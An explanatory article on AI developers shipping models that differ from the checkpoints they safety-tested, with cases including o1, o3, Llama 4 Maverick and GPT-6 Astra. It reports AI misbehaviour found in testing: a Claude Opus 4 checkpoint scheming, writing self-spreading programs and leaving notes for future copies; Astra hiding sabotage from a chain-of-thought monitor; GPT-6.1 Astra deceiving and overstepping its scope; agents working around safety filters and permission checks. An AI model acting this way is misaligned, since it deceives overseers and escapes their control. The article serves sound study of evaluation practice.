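# Releasing an AI model that differs from the version that was evaluated

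## What it means to release the model that was tested

Companies that build large AI models test them before release to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm and whether it behaves badly without being asked to. They usually keep working on the model during testing, so the version they release often differs from the one they tested. Developers and their critics disagree about how much this matters.

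In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave its safety testers. They had six months to test GPT-4, the company's 2023 model, but only days to test o3, which was about to launch, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI had also been testing checkpoints, which are saved states of a model still in training, and then releasing a later state. A former member of its technical staff told the newspaper it was "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated", as quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*.

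According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* uses the phrase "near final" instead. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, said OpenAI had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Another complaint in the FT report also concerned which version was tested. OpenAI had promised to test customised copies of its models, which testers would train further on a dangerous task to imitate what a determined misuser might do. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping that promise. In its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI gave a result of this kind only for GPT-4o, an older and less capable model. Those two models differ much more than a checkpoint differs from its finished form, but in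 both cases a result from one model is used in place of a result from another.

### From training run to product

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training means adjusting the weights. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The resulting model has learned many facts and skills but makes a poor product. For example, it may respond to a question by writing more questions.

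Post-training turns this raw model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and reward it for outputs that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. This stage shapes how the model follows instructions, what it refuses and how it uses tools such as a web browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training as making the model an assistant that fits the values in Claude's "constitution", the company's document on how its Claude models should behave.

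Training software saves the weights at intervals, and each saved state is called a checkpoint (Anthropic's word is "snapshot"). One project produces many checkpoints, and they do not all form a single progression from worse to better. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, and used it to test whether the model could run a covert political influence campaign. A reader therefore learns little from the statement that a company tested a checkpoint, since it might date from before the model had learned to refuse anything or from the last day of post-training.

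The release candidate is the checkpoint that the developer intends to ship unless testing stops it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for the gravest risks, uses the term "deployment candidate model". Testers would ideally do all their work on that candidate, but many start earlier. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it brought in more than 100 outside red teamers, people who attack a model to find its faults. They worked for several months on snapshots from different stages of training and safety work, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Some of their findings must therefore describe weights that never shipped.

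The developer writes up the results in a system card, also called a model card, and usually publishes it on launch day. These cards are now long documents, and the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages.

What customers then use is a deployed system, which is the weights plus everything that the developer serves with them:

- a system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of each conversation;
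- filters, often smaller models that read the traffic and block some of it;
- tools, and routing software that decides which of several models will answer;
- an inference budget, which caps how much computing the model may spend on a reply;
- a numerical precision, since weights stored with fewer digits are cheaper to run.

A developer can change any of these without touching the weights. Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products. Fable 5.1, for the general public, has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1, for vetted customers, has looser ones. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

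These surroundings affect test results. When Anthropic tested the model on its own chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. The inference budget also matters. OpenAI noted alongside its published scores for its Astra model that each was the maximum at any effort setting, and it openly acknowledges that the ChatGPT most people use may differ slightly, as Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported. "The model that was tested" can therefore mean the weights alone or the whole deployed system, and a company may release the exact weights it tested inside a system that nobody tested.

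### What the tests measure

Safety testers measure capability, propensity and the strength of safeguards. A late change to a model can affect one of these without affecting another, so a general assurance that two versions are close does little to show that the test results still apply.

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it do so. The developer sets a danger threshold in advance and checks whether the model reaches it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, for example, if it would help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 could. Under the Preparedness Framework, testers should try to get everything out of the model that a capable attacker could, using the most powerful settings and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, run code and try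 again). They should also use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may mean building a separate variant. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because better scaffolding may later draw more out of the same weights.

The separate variant complicates the former employee's complaint. Testers use a refusal-free model, which the company does not intend to release, because the releasable model's refusals would hide part of its ability. In capability testing, some difference between the tested and the shipped model is deliberate and makes the test stricter. The result applies to the released model because the variant came from the same weights, or very nearly the same. If the developer trains the release candidate for another month, the variant no longer shows what the shipped model can do.

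Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving or flattering its users. Anthropic measures it partly with an automated audit of behaviour and partly by monitoring the model's use inside the company. On the audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, but better than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent models, more often following instructions to assert something false when the stakes looked low. Separate models differ more than successive checkpoints of one model do, but these results show that a model can improve on one kind of honesty while getting worse on another.

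Differences between versions are harder to detect when the behaviour is rare. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1's outputs and found that fewer than 0.01% involved working around safety filters or broken permission controls or, in a few cases, starting helper agents with permission checks switched off. If the rate were one in 10,000 outputs, the upper limit of that figure, a test of 1,000 outputs would have about a 90% chance of finding no cases. Two checkpoints could therefore both pass such a test even if one misbehaved several times as often as the other.

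Safeguard tests check whether refusals and filters hold up under attack, typically from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past them. The results apply only to the combination of model and filters that was tested. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic adjusted the filters to raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, and it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. If it retuned the filters a month later, that finding would no longer apply to the released system, even if the weights were unchanged. Changing the model matters too, because a successful jailbreak is more useful to an attacker when the model is more capable. Anthropic said it set Fable 5.1's filters cautiously, so that they block some harmless requests, because the model is more skilled at cyberattacks.

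### Identity, equivalence and disclosure

People who agree with the former employee's remark may have any of three rules in mind, and a developer can follow one while breaking another. A hypothetical company makes the differences easier to see.

Larkspur will launch its first model on 25 March. On 1 March it freezes checkpoint A as the release candidate and starts three weeks of testing. The danger threshold on its biology test is 60 points, and A scores 40, give or take two points between runs. That leaves a safety margin of 20 points, the gap between the tested version's score and the threshold. Meanwhile, another team continues post-training because A handles spreadsheets poorly, and on 18 March it produces checkpoint B, which handles them better.

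Under the identity norm, a developer ships exactly the weights and settings that it tested. Larkspur releases A with the system prompt, filters, inference budget and precision that the testers had, and its customers put up with the spreadsheet problems. If it prefers B, it tests B from the beginning and launches in April. The norm appeals because no one has to judge whether a change was important. It still requires some interpretation, since Larkspur ran its biology test on a refusal-free variant that it does not sell, and a workable identity norm has to allow variants made from the shipped weights. The norm also does not make a release safe, because a company that tested a dangerous model and shipped it unchanged would comply.

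Under the equivalence norm, a developer may ship a different version from the one it tested if it has shown that the shipped version is no more dangerous. Larkspur runs a shorter set of tests on B. The biology score is 41, which is within the test's normal variation, the behaviour audit finds no more deception than before, and the filters stop the same attacks, so Larkspur ships B. The norm only rules out added danger, so B may be far better at spreadsheets or worse at biology.

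Suppose B had scored 48 instead. It would be more capable than A in the area that worries people, but still 12 points below the threshold. Two people who both ask for equivalence might then disagree about releasing it. One who wants the released version to be no more dangerous than the tested one would stop the release, while one who wants only the same conclusion to hold, that the model is below the threshold, would allow it.

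They might also disagree about who has to show what. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models that the company fine-tunes (trains further), distils (uses to train another, usually smaller, model) or quantizes (stores at lower precision). If the original model fell below the High threshold, the derived model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. A rule like this, which presumes equivalence, would let Larkspur rely on A's results for B until somebody had grounds for suspicion, whereas a stricter rule would require evidence of equivalence first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, has a provision between the two. It has OpenAI record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold.

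The former employee had said that the model released should be the one that was tested. OpenAI told the FT that the two models were "nearly identical", conceding that they differed and asking readers to accept that the difference was harmless. The phrase could refer to the weights, the test scores or the behaviour.

Under the disclosure norm, a developer may ship any version it likes but must state which version each result describes. Suppose Larkspur ships B without testing it. Beside the biology score in the system card, it states that the figure comes from the 1 March checkpoint, that the released model is the 18 March checkpoint, and that nobody has run the test on the later one. Larkspur has fully complied, even though B's biology score is unknown. The norm keeps readers from mistaking the earlier checkpoint's score for B's, but leaves them to decide what to do about the missing result.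 Anthropic follows a similar practice when it states that its results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise specified, and notes which of the two products it tested. Poor disclosure was part of the complaint against OpenAI's o1 release. Mowshowitz writes in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the system card contained data that did not reflect the model OpenAI had shipped.

A careful company can still fail on disclosure. If Larkspur had retested B properly but printed A's scores in the card without labeling them as A's, it would have met the equivalence norm and still misled its readers. Identity can also be lost after launch. If Larkspur ships A just as it was tested, then rewrites the system prompt in April without telling anyone (a silent update), its customers are using a system that the March tests did not cover.

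## Why models change between testing and release

Larkspur ended up with two checkpoints because one team kept training the model while another tested it. Real developers also keep training during testing. They may also compress the weights to make the model cheaper to run, adjust prompts and filters shortly before launch, and sell settings that let the model compute for longer. Sometimes they change the model because it did badly in the tests, which is the hardest case to judge.

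### Training that continues during the tests

Some safety tests finish within hours, such as a few hundred multiple-choice questions about biology that a computer can grade. Testing whether a model would deceive its developer takes longer, because specialists have to invent situations in which deception would benefit the model, read what it did and rule out simple misunderstandings. The developer could pause post-training while they work, but would lose weeks of improvement in skills such as coding or following instructions.

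This extra training can be aimed at making the model more useful and also change something that safety testers care about. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra became better at controlling its own chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) during reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards good outputs. OpenAI does not want this ability to grow, because its monitoring software reads the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Measuring the ability only on an early checkpoint would have underestimated it in the finished model.

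Outside testers usually have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, has the fullest list of their testing periods. Miclchen drafted the list with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the entries. It covers only tests with published lengths, so it may not be typical of the industry. Among recent models, GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented period. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, which left six days to act on anything METR had found.

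Testers had much less time with Claude Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had three working days with it before the launch on 5 February 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

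The table below lists other periods from miclchen, with the last row from OpenAI.

| Model and launch date | Outside tester | Testing period |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
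| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | three weeks, with access from 10 July |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | less than a week, with access from 22 September |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 2 to 9 April |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

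All of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests for most such tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that with more time, testers could design tests for the particular model, run them again and fix the ones that went wrong. Developers hesitate to give them more time, they write, because a longer test takes up staff who must oversee it, and it can disrupt the release schedule.

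If the launch date is fixed and training runs almost up to it, a developer can offer outside testers a long test of an early version or a short test of a late one. METR started testing GPT-5 four weeks before launch, when the model could still change. Apollo tested what OpenAI called a "near-final, representative version" of Astra, but for only three days. Apollo found little misbehaviour but did not regard this as substantial evidence of how the model would behave in use. This was partly because the test was short and partly because Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested.

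Testing can continue after a model is released. Red teamers tested GPT-4o from early March until late June 2024, but OpenAI released it on 13 May. Anything they found in the last six weeks came too late to affect the decision to release it.

### Changes to how the model runs

Compression can greatly reduce the hardware a developer needs to run a model. A model with 500 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory and has to be spread over many expensive chips. Storing each weight in 8 bits halves the memory, and 4 bits halves it again. The developer can then serve more customers with the same hardware, often faster. Using fewer bits also rounds every weight slightly. Most answers stay much the same, but the rounding errors add up as the model computes, and some answers change.

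Engineers can compress a model's weights only after training has produced them. If safety testers have already started on the uncompressed checkpoint to save time, customers will receive a compressed model that nobody has tested in that exact form. The developer can avoid this by testing the compressed copy, but then the testers have to wait for it.

Prompts and filters can change even later. If a red teamer finds a new jailbreak two days before launch, an engineer can add a line to the system prompt or retrain a small filter within hours.

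Developers also have good reason to leave some of this work until the end, because they do not know how strict the safeguards must be until they know what the model can do. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra after concluding that the model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also built a new system to monitor customers' use of Astra, based on the one it ran for its own employees.

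The public version of Astra refuses some tasks the model can do. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, but the launched version will not write proof-of-concept exploits (demonstrations that an attack works), according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserved the strongest abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

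In cases like these, the deployed system should be safer than the weights alone. OpenAI relies on this when it runs its main jailbreak tests without the production filters to see how well the model resists by itself. But a late change can also add risk. A model that can only write text might wrongly advise a user to delete a folder. Once the developer connects it to the user's files, it can delete the folder itself, which tests of the text-only version would not have covered.

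Finally, developers sell the same weights with different amounts of computing power. A customer who pays more may get a model that reasons for longer, or one that makes several attempts and keeps the best. This lets the developer offer another product without training a new model. A single product name can also cover several models, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* notes of GPT-5.

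Testing only the setting that uses the most computing is roughly adequate for measuring capability, since the model is most capable there, but not for measuring propensity. In Apollo's tests, Astra remarked on being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" effort setting and in 50.6% at "max". If a model behaves better when it believes it is being tested, its results at "max" could look too good.

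Less computing can also cause problems. OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out a small act of sabotage during a coding task and hide it from a monitor that saw only the chain of thought. Astra evaded the monitor more easily at low effort, since it was more likely to reveal something about the sabotage when it had more room to reason. A developer that tested only the highest setting would have missed this weakness at lower settings.

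### The repair dilemma

The changes described so far are mostly commercial or technical choices, and a developer could postpone many of them. Repairs are harder to postpone, because everyone wants a serious fault fixed when testers find one. But the fix produces a new model, and the test results so far are for the old one. As testers find more faults and the developer fixes them, the earlier results apply less to the model the company releases.

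Suppose that on 12 March Larkspur's testers find that checkpoint A often reports unfinished work as finished. Engineers retrain it for three days, and the repaired model passes the test that A failed. But the biology test takes three weeks, and the testers were running it on A. Larkspur can launch the repaired model on 25 March with A's biology result, or restart the biology test on the repaired model and launch in April.

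The second round might reveal another fault. If every three-week round has an even chance of revealing a fault that needs repair, Larkspur will need two rounds on average, or six weeks. If the chance is four in five, it will need five rounds, or 15 weeks. The chance should fall as the worst faults are fixed, so the wait would probably be shorter. Still, a company that promises to retest everything after every repair cannot know when it will launch.

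Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint and found that it schemed and deceived at high rates when deception would help it reach a goal. For example, it tried to write self-spreading programs and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that checkpoint, even inside the company.

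Anthropic did not release the early checkpoint. It attributed the behaviour at least partly to the model being too willing to follow system prompt instructions, trained the model further to reduce this, and released a later version in May 2025. In the system card, it published Apollo's advice and said it did not expect those exact findings to apply to the final model.

Testing worked as it should in one respect, since outsiders found a dangerous fault and the developer changed the model before customers could use it. But Apollo's published assessment covered only the early checkpoint, so the evidence that the fix worked came from Anthropic. A second test by Apollo would have been better evidence, though Anthropic's explanation was plausible. Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal at all costs, and a model that obeys such instructions less readily should scheme less in those scenarios.

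Even rerunning the failed test can mislead, because the repair may have taught the model to pass that test without removing the underlying behavior. If engineers train a model on 500 jailbreaks and then test it on the same 500, a good score is little evidence that it will resist others. After a repair, testers therefore need some new questions as well as the old ones. As a precaution with Astra, OpenAI used AI models to write jailbreak prompts and took half of the prompts in each test from an attacker model that had not helped produce the training data.

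OpenAI, by contrast, confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did not quite meet the company's bar for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. It also did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

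The decision to cancel GPT-6.1 meant giving up what OpenAI had expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The faults also mattered most in that kind of work, since a user who leaves a model alone for hours relies on its report of what it did. But waiting was easier for OpenAI than for most developers, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and its customers already had a strong new model.

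By withdrawing the model, OpenAI avoided having to argue that a hurried repair had worked. But the next Astra model it released, GPT-6.2 Astra, contained a repair for a different fault. That model came out in November with its own system card. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI had found that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the model would refuse. Mowshowitz praised the company for reporting this plainly but judged that the change had only partly solved the problem.

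### What a freeze costs

A developer could avoid most of these problems by freezing the model's weights and settings until testing ends, but this would delay the release. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that meeting the standards required for a model this capable had taken "some extra time". In July 2025, he postponed the launch of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, a week before the planned date to allow more safety tests. That was its second delay, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). Delay is easiest to justify for an open-weight model because the developer cannot take the weights back once people have downloaded them.

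Delay can also reduce safety if customers spend the extra weeks using an older, worse-behaved model. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 coding tasks and found serious misbehaviour in 34 cases with Astra and 73 with Sol. If those figures are right, people spent each extra week of testing relying on a model that misbehaved about twice as often. This argument holds only if the new model is safer, and the developer needs the tests to know that. Newer models are not always safer. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, did worse than the older GPT-6 Astra.

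A freeze also leaves known faults in place. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. Had it frozen the weights before that training, it would have released a model it already knew how to improve. Advocates of a freeze can avoid this by allowing the repair and asking for a new round of tests, but that lengthens the delay and gives the developer a reason to leave minor faults alone.

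Supporters of strict testing reply that a freeze can be short if computers do most of the testing. For example, to compare Astra with Sol, OpenAI took past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and replayed each conversation up to the last step. The new model then produced that step, another AI model imitated the software tools' responses, and a monitoring program graded the result. People could not examine 54,218 tasks by hand in the days before a launch, but a developer with enough computing power could repeat the whole test on every release candidate.

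A test of this size can also pick up rare misbehaviour, such as Astra's 34 cases, which amount to 0.063% of the tasks. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that Astra still resists them, and uses automated attackers to look for new ones.

METR has also automated part of its work. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and caught many cases of cheating. But METR still relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading, and it could not get those answers through automation.

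Automated tests have weaknesses too. When OpenAI asked an AI judge to pick the real conversation from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the simulations were still somewhat recognisable. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models. The comparison with Sol still held when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, though a model may be aware of a test without its reasoning showing it.

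The reply is therefore strongest for tests that already exist. Repeating a test mostly takes computing, whereas inventing a good one takes people and time, which Apollo lacked with Opus 4.6. A developer could give outsiders an early checkpoint to develop tests on, then freeze the release candidate for a few days while they rerun them. Outsiders would still need time to investigate anything unexpected, and if they found a serious fault, the developer would again have to choose between a repair and a delay.

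## Cases in which published results described a different version

A developer that keeps training a model during testing may publish scores for a version that no customer can use. Outsiders seldom notice, because they can examine only the released version. They did notice a mismatch with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and later with o3, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-6 Astra. The dispute over o1 was about safety tests, while the later disputes were mostly about advertised performance.

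### o1's safety tests

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 to replace o1-preview, which had come out in September. Its system card distinguished the released model from a near-final checkpoint, on which OpenAI had run its tests for the most serious risks. OpenAI described the changes between the two as incremental post-training and said the checkpoint's results still applied to the release.

The difference drew attention because some scores looked wrong. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, pointed out that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways by OpenAI's own benchmarks. He guessed that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run some benchmarks on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange in his critique of the card.

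The American and British AI safety institutes found a similar pattern when they tested an early version of o1 that often made mistakes in calling software tools and formatting its output. The table compares some of the scores they published for it (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) with those for o1-preview. For Cybench, a puzzle counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The other scores are average success rates for a single attempt.

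| Test | o1-preview | Early o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bugged Tools: use software tools that may be faulty, and notice when they are | 73% | 24% |
| Agent Corrections: find the mistake in another agent's work | 80% | 40% |
| Make REST API: build a small web service | 100% | 80% |
| GAIA level 1: answer practical questions, partly by browsing the web | 44% | 50% |
| Local Research: find facts in stored papers and websites | 54% | 73% |
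| Cybench: solve hacking puzzles | 35% | 45% |

The gap on Bugged Tools is too large to be chance, since the test has 1,000 variants. Agent Corrections has only five, so its result is much less certain. Formatting mistakes could explain much of both results. In such tests, a program reads and runs each command the model writes, so a model that gets the format wrong can fail a task it could otherwise do.

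The institutes adjusted their software to help o1 recover from these mistakes. They still warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1. However, they once failed to distinguish clearly between the tested and released versions, describing the model they had tested as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024".

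Roon said the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way", and later figures partly support this. In *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers*, published on 17 December, OpenAI (2024) reported that o1 solved 48.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, against 41.3% for o1-preview. On a 2024 mathematics competition, o1 scored 79.2% against 42.0%. But these results came from another version, which OpenAI had post-trained further since the launch. OpenAI said this version kept the frontier capabilities it had evaluated in the system card. Less than two weeks after the launch, OpenAI was therefore relying on tests of the near-final checkpoint for two later sets of weights.

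Roon also said that OpenAI had published the older results because rapid progress meant it had to write more of these cards, and because the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. This is a fair reason not to mind an unflattering score, but not a good reason to rely on one, because a weak checkpoint can score below a danger threshold that the finished model would cross. A low score from a weaker model is therefore little evidence that the finished model is safe, unless the developer has left a large enough safety margin.

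Mowshowitz similarly objected that OpenAI had communicated badly and might not have tested the released model in many of the ways that mattered for safety. He called its cybersecurity result "completely obsolete". On 11 December he asked the company which results described the released o1, and two days later he had received no substantive answer. He also complained that OpenAI had labelled the results as o1's without noting that they were out of date. The card's list of checkpoints partly addresses this complaint, but a reader who saw only a chart labelled "o1" would not know which version it described.

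Results from outside evaluators also caused confusion about which version had been tested. METR found that o1, with software tailored to it, performed about as well as people given two hours per task. Mowshowitz assumed that METR had tested the final model because the result was so strong, but METR had received an earlier checkpoint. METR judged about 70% of the model's failures to be probably spurious, for example because the model had misused the tools it was given. A later version that handled tools better could have done considerably more.

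Nobody has shown that the mismatch did any harm. OpenAI rated o1 Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Its rules at the time allowed it to release models rated Medium or below with safeguards in place. Even if o1 belonged one level higher in both Low categories, OpenAI could still have released it. Mowshowitz would not have been surprised by an error of that size, though he would have been surprised if the true rating was High.

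OpenAI may have made such an error on autonomy. Eight weeks later, it rated a smaller model, o3-mini, Medium in that category, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025) gives as the main evidence a score of 61% on SWE-bench Verified with OpenAI's internal tools. With a simpler setup, o3-mini scored 39% and o1 scored 48%. OpenAI did not report a score for o1 with the internal tools, but o1 might well have matched o3-mini with them, since it did better with the simpler setup.

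The o3-mini card states which results came from a near-final checkpoint and which came from the launched model. The 61% score came from a checkpoint that differed slightly from the launch candidate, so OpenAI had raised the rating based on a version it did not release. That erred on the side of caution. It would be dangerous if OpenAI tested a weaker checkpoint and therefore gave a Medium rating to a model that belonged at High, the level at which its rules barred release.

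### The two versions of o3

OpenAI first showed a stronger version of o3 than the one it later released. In December 2024, four months before the release, the company announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI. The problems are new and unpublished, so that a model cannot have seen the answers in training. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2% of them.

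OpenAI also invited the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, to test this early o3 on ARC-AGI-1, its benchmark of reasoning puzzles. The model scored 76% within the foundation's cost limit and 88% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later Epoch published its own FrontierMath score for the released model, which was around 10%. The ARC Prize Foundation then measured 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but the foundation did not count this result because the tasks it answered first tended to be easier.

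OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the two models were different. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), customers could not buy as much computing per question as the early version had used. OpenAI had also tuned the released model for chat and other products and added the ability to read images. It had trained the early version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released version directly on the benchmark. The fall in the ARC scores therefore has several possible causes, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed.

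Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's FrontierMath score and Epoch's. OpenAI may have used better scaffolding or more computing power, or the gap may reflect different problem sets, since OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290. The change of problems probably does not explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on the 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the set of 290 included all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and no others would still have scored 15.5%.

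OpenAI had been open about the conditions of its December test. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said at the announcement that the 25% score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". The results it published that month also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana. When OpenAI released o3, Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said the company had optimised the model for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ from those in December. He still thought it was a much better model, partly because users would get answers sooner.

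Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that o3 came behind OpenAI's smaller o4-mini and o3-mini in Epoch's April results. A customer who remembered the 25% figure might therefore have bought o3 for mathematical work that a smaller model did better.

The December claim was also hard to check when OpenAI made it. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to some of the problems, and Epoch did not help run the company's test. In January, Epoch drew criticism for disclosing the funding only after the o3 announcement. That dispute was about independence, but it made an outside test of the released model more valuable.

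Some safety tests of o3 also used versions other than the final one. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the company gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the launch candidates, but METR evaluated only earlier checkpoints. Red teamers looking for weaknesses in how the models handled images received several checkpoints over the testing period, and OpenAI pooled the results, so readers cannot tell whether the last checkpoint was safer than the first.

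### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place, but the version that earned this score was not available to download. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard run by LMArena, where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

The model behind that score was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta released the weights of a different version to the public, and that version came 32nd when LMArena ranked it. It finished below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

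Meta had disclosed part of this. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog pointed out that Meta's announcement credited the score to "an experimental chat version". LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had entered this one under an accurate name. But Meta did not say that the result did not apply to the freely available model, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

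After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so that people could read the answers themselves. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also changed its rules to prevent a repeat.

Some of the experimental model's success came from the length and formatting of its answers. When LMArena adjusted its rankings for features such as these, the model fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The released version ranked much lower, at 32nd, so length and formatting do not seem to explain the whole difference between the two versions.

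The reader of Mowshowitz's blog suspected another cause. Meta seemed to have entered at least seven prototypes under different names, which would let it publish only the best score. If seven equally good models each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 13 points too high. The reader had no proof that Meta had done this, and an error of that size would not explain a fall of 30 places. But choosing the best of several scores would inflate the published result even if the company released the winning model.

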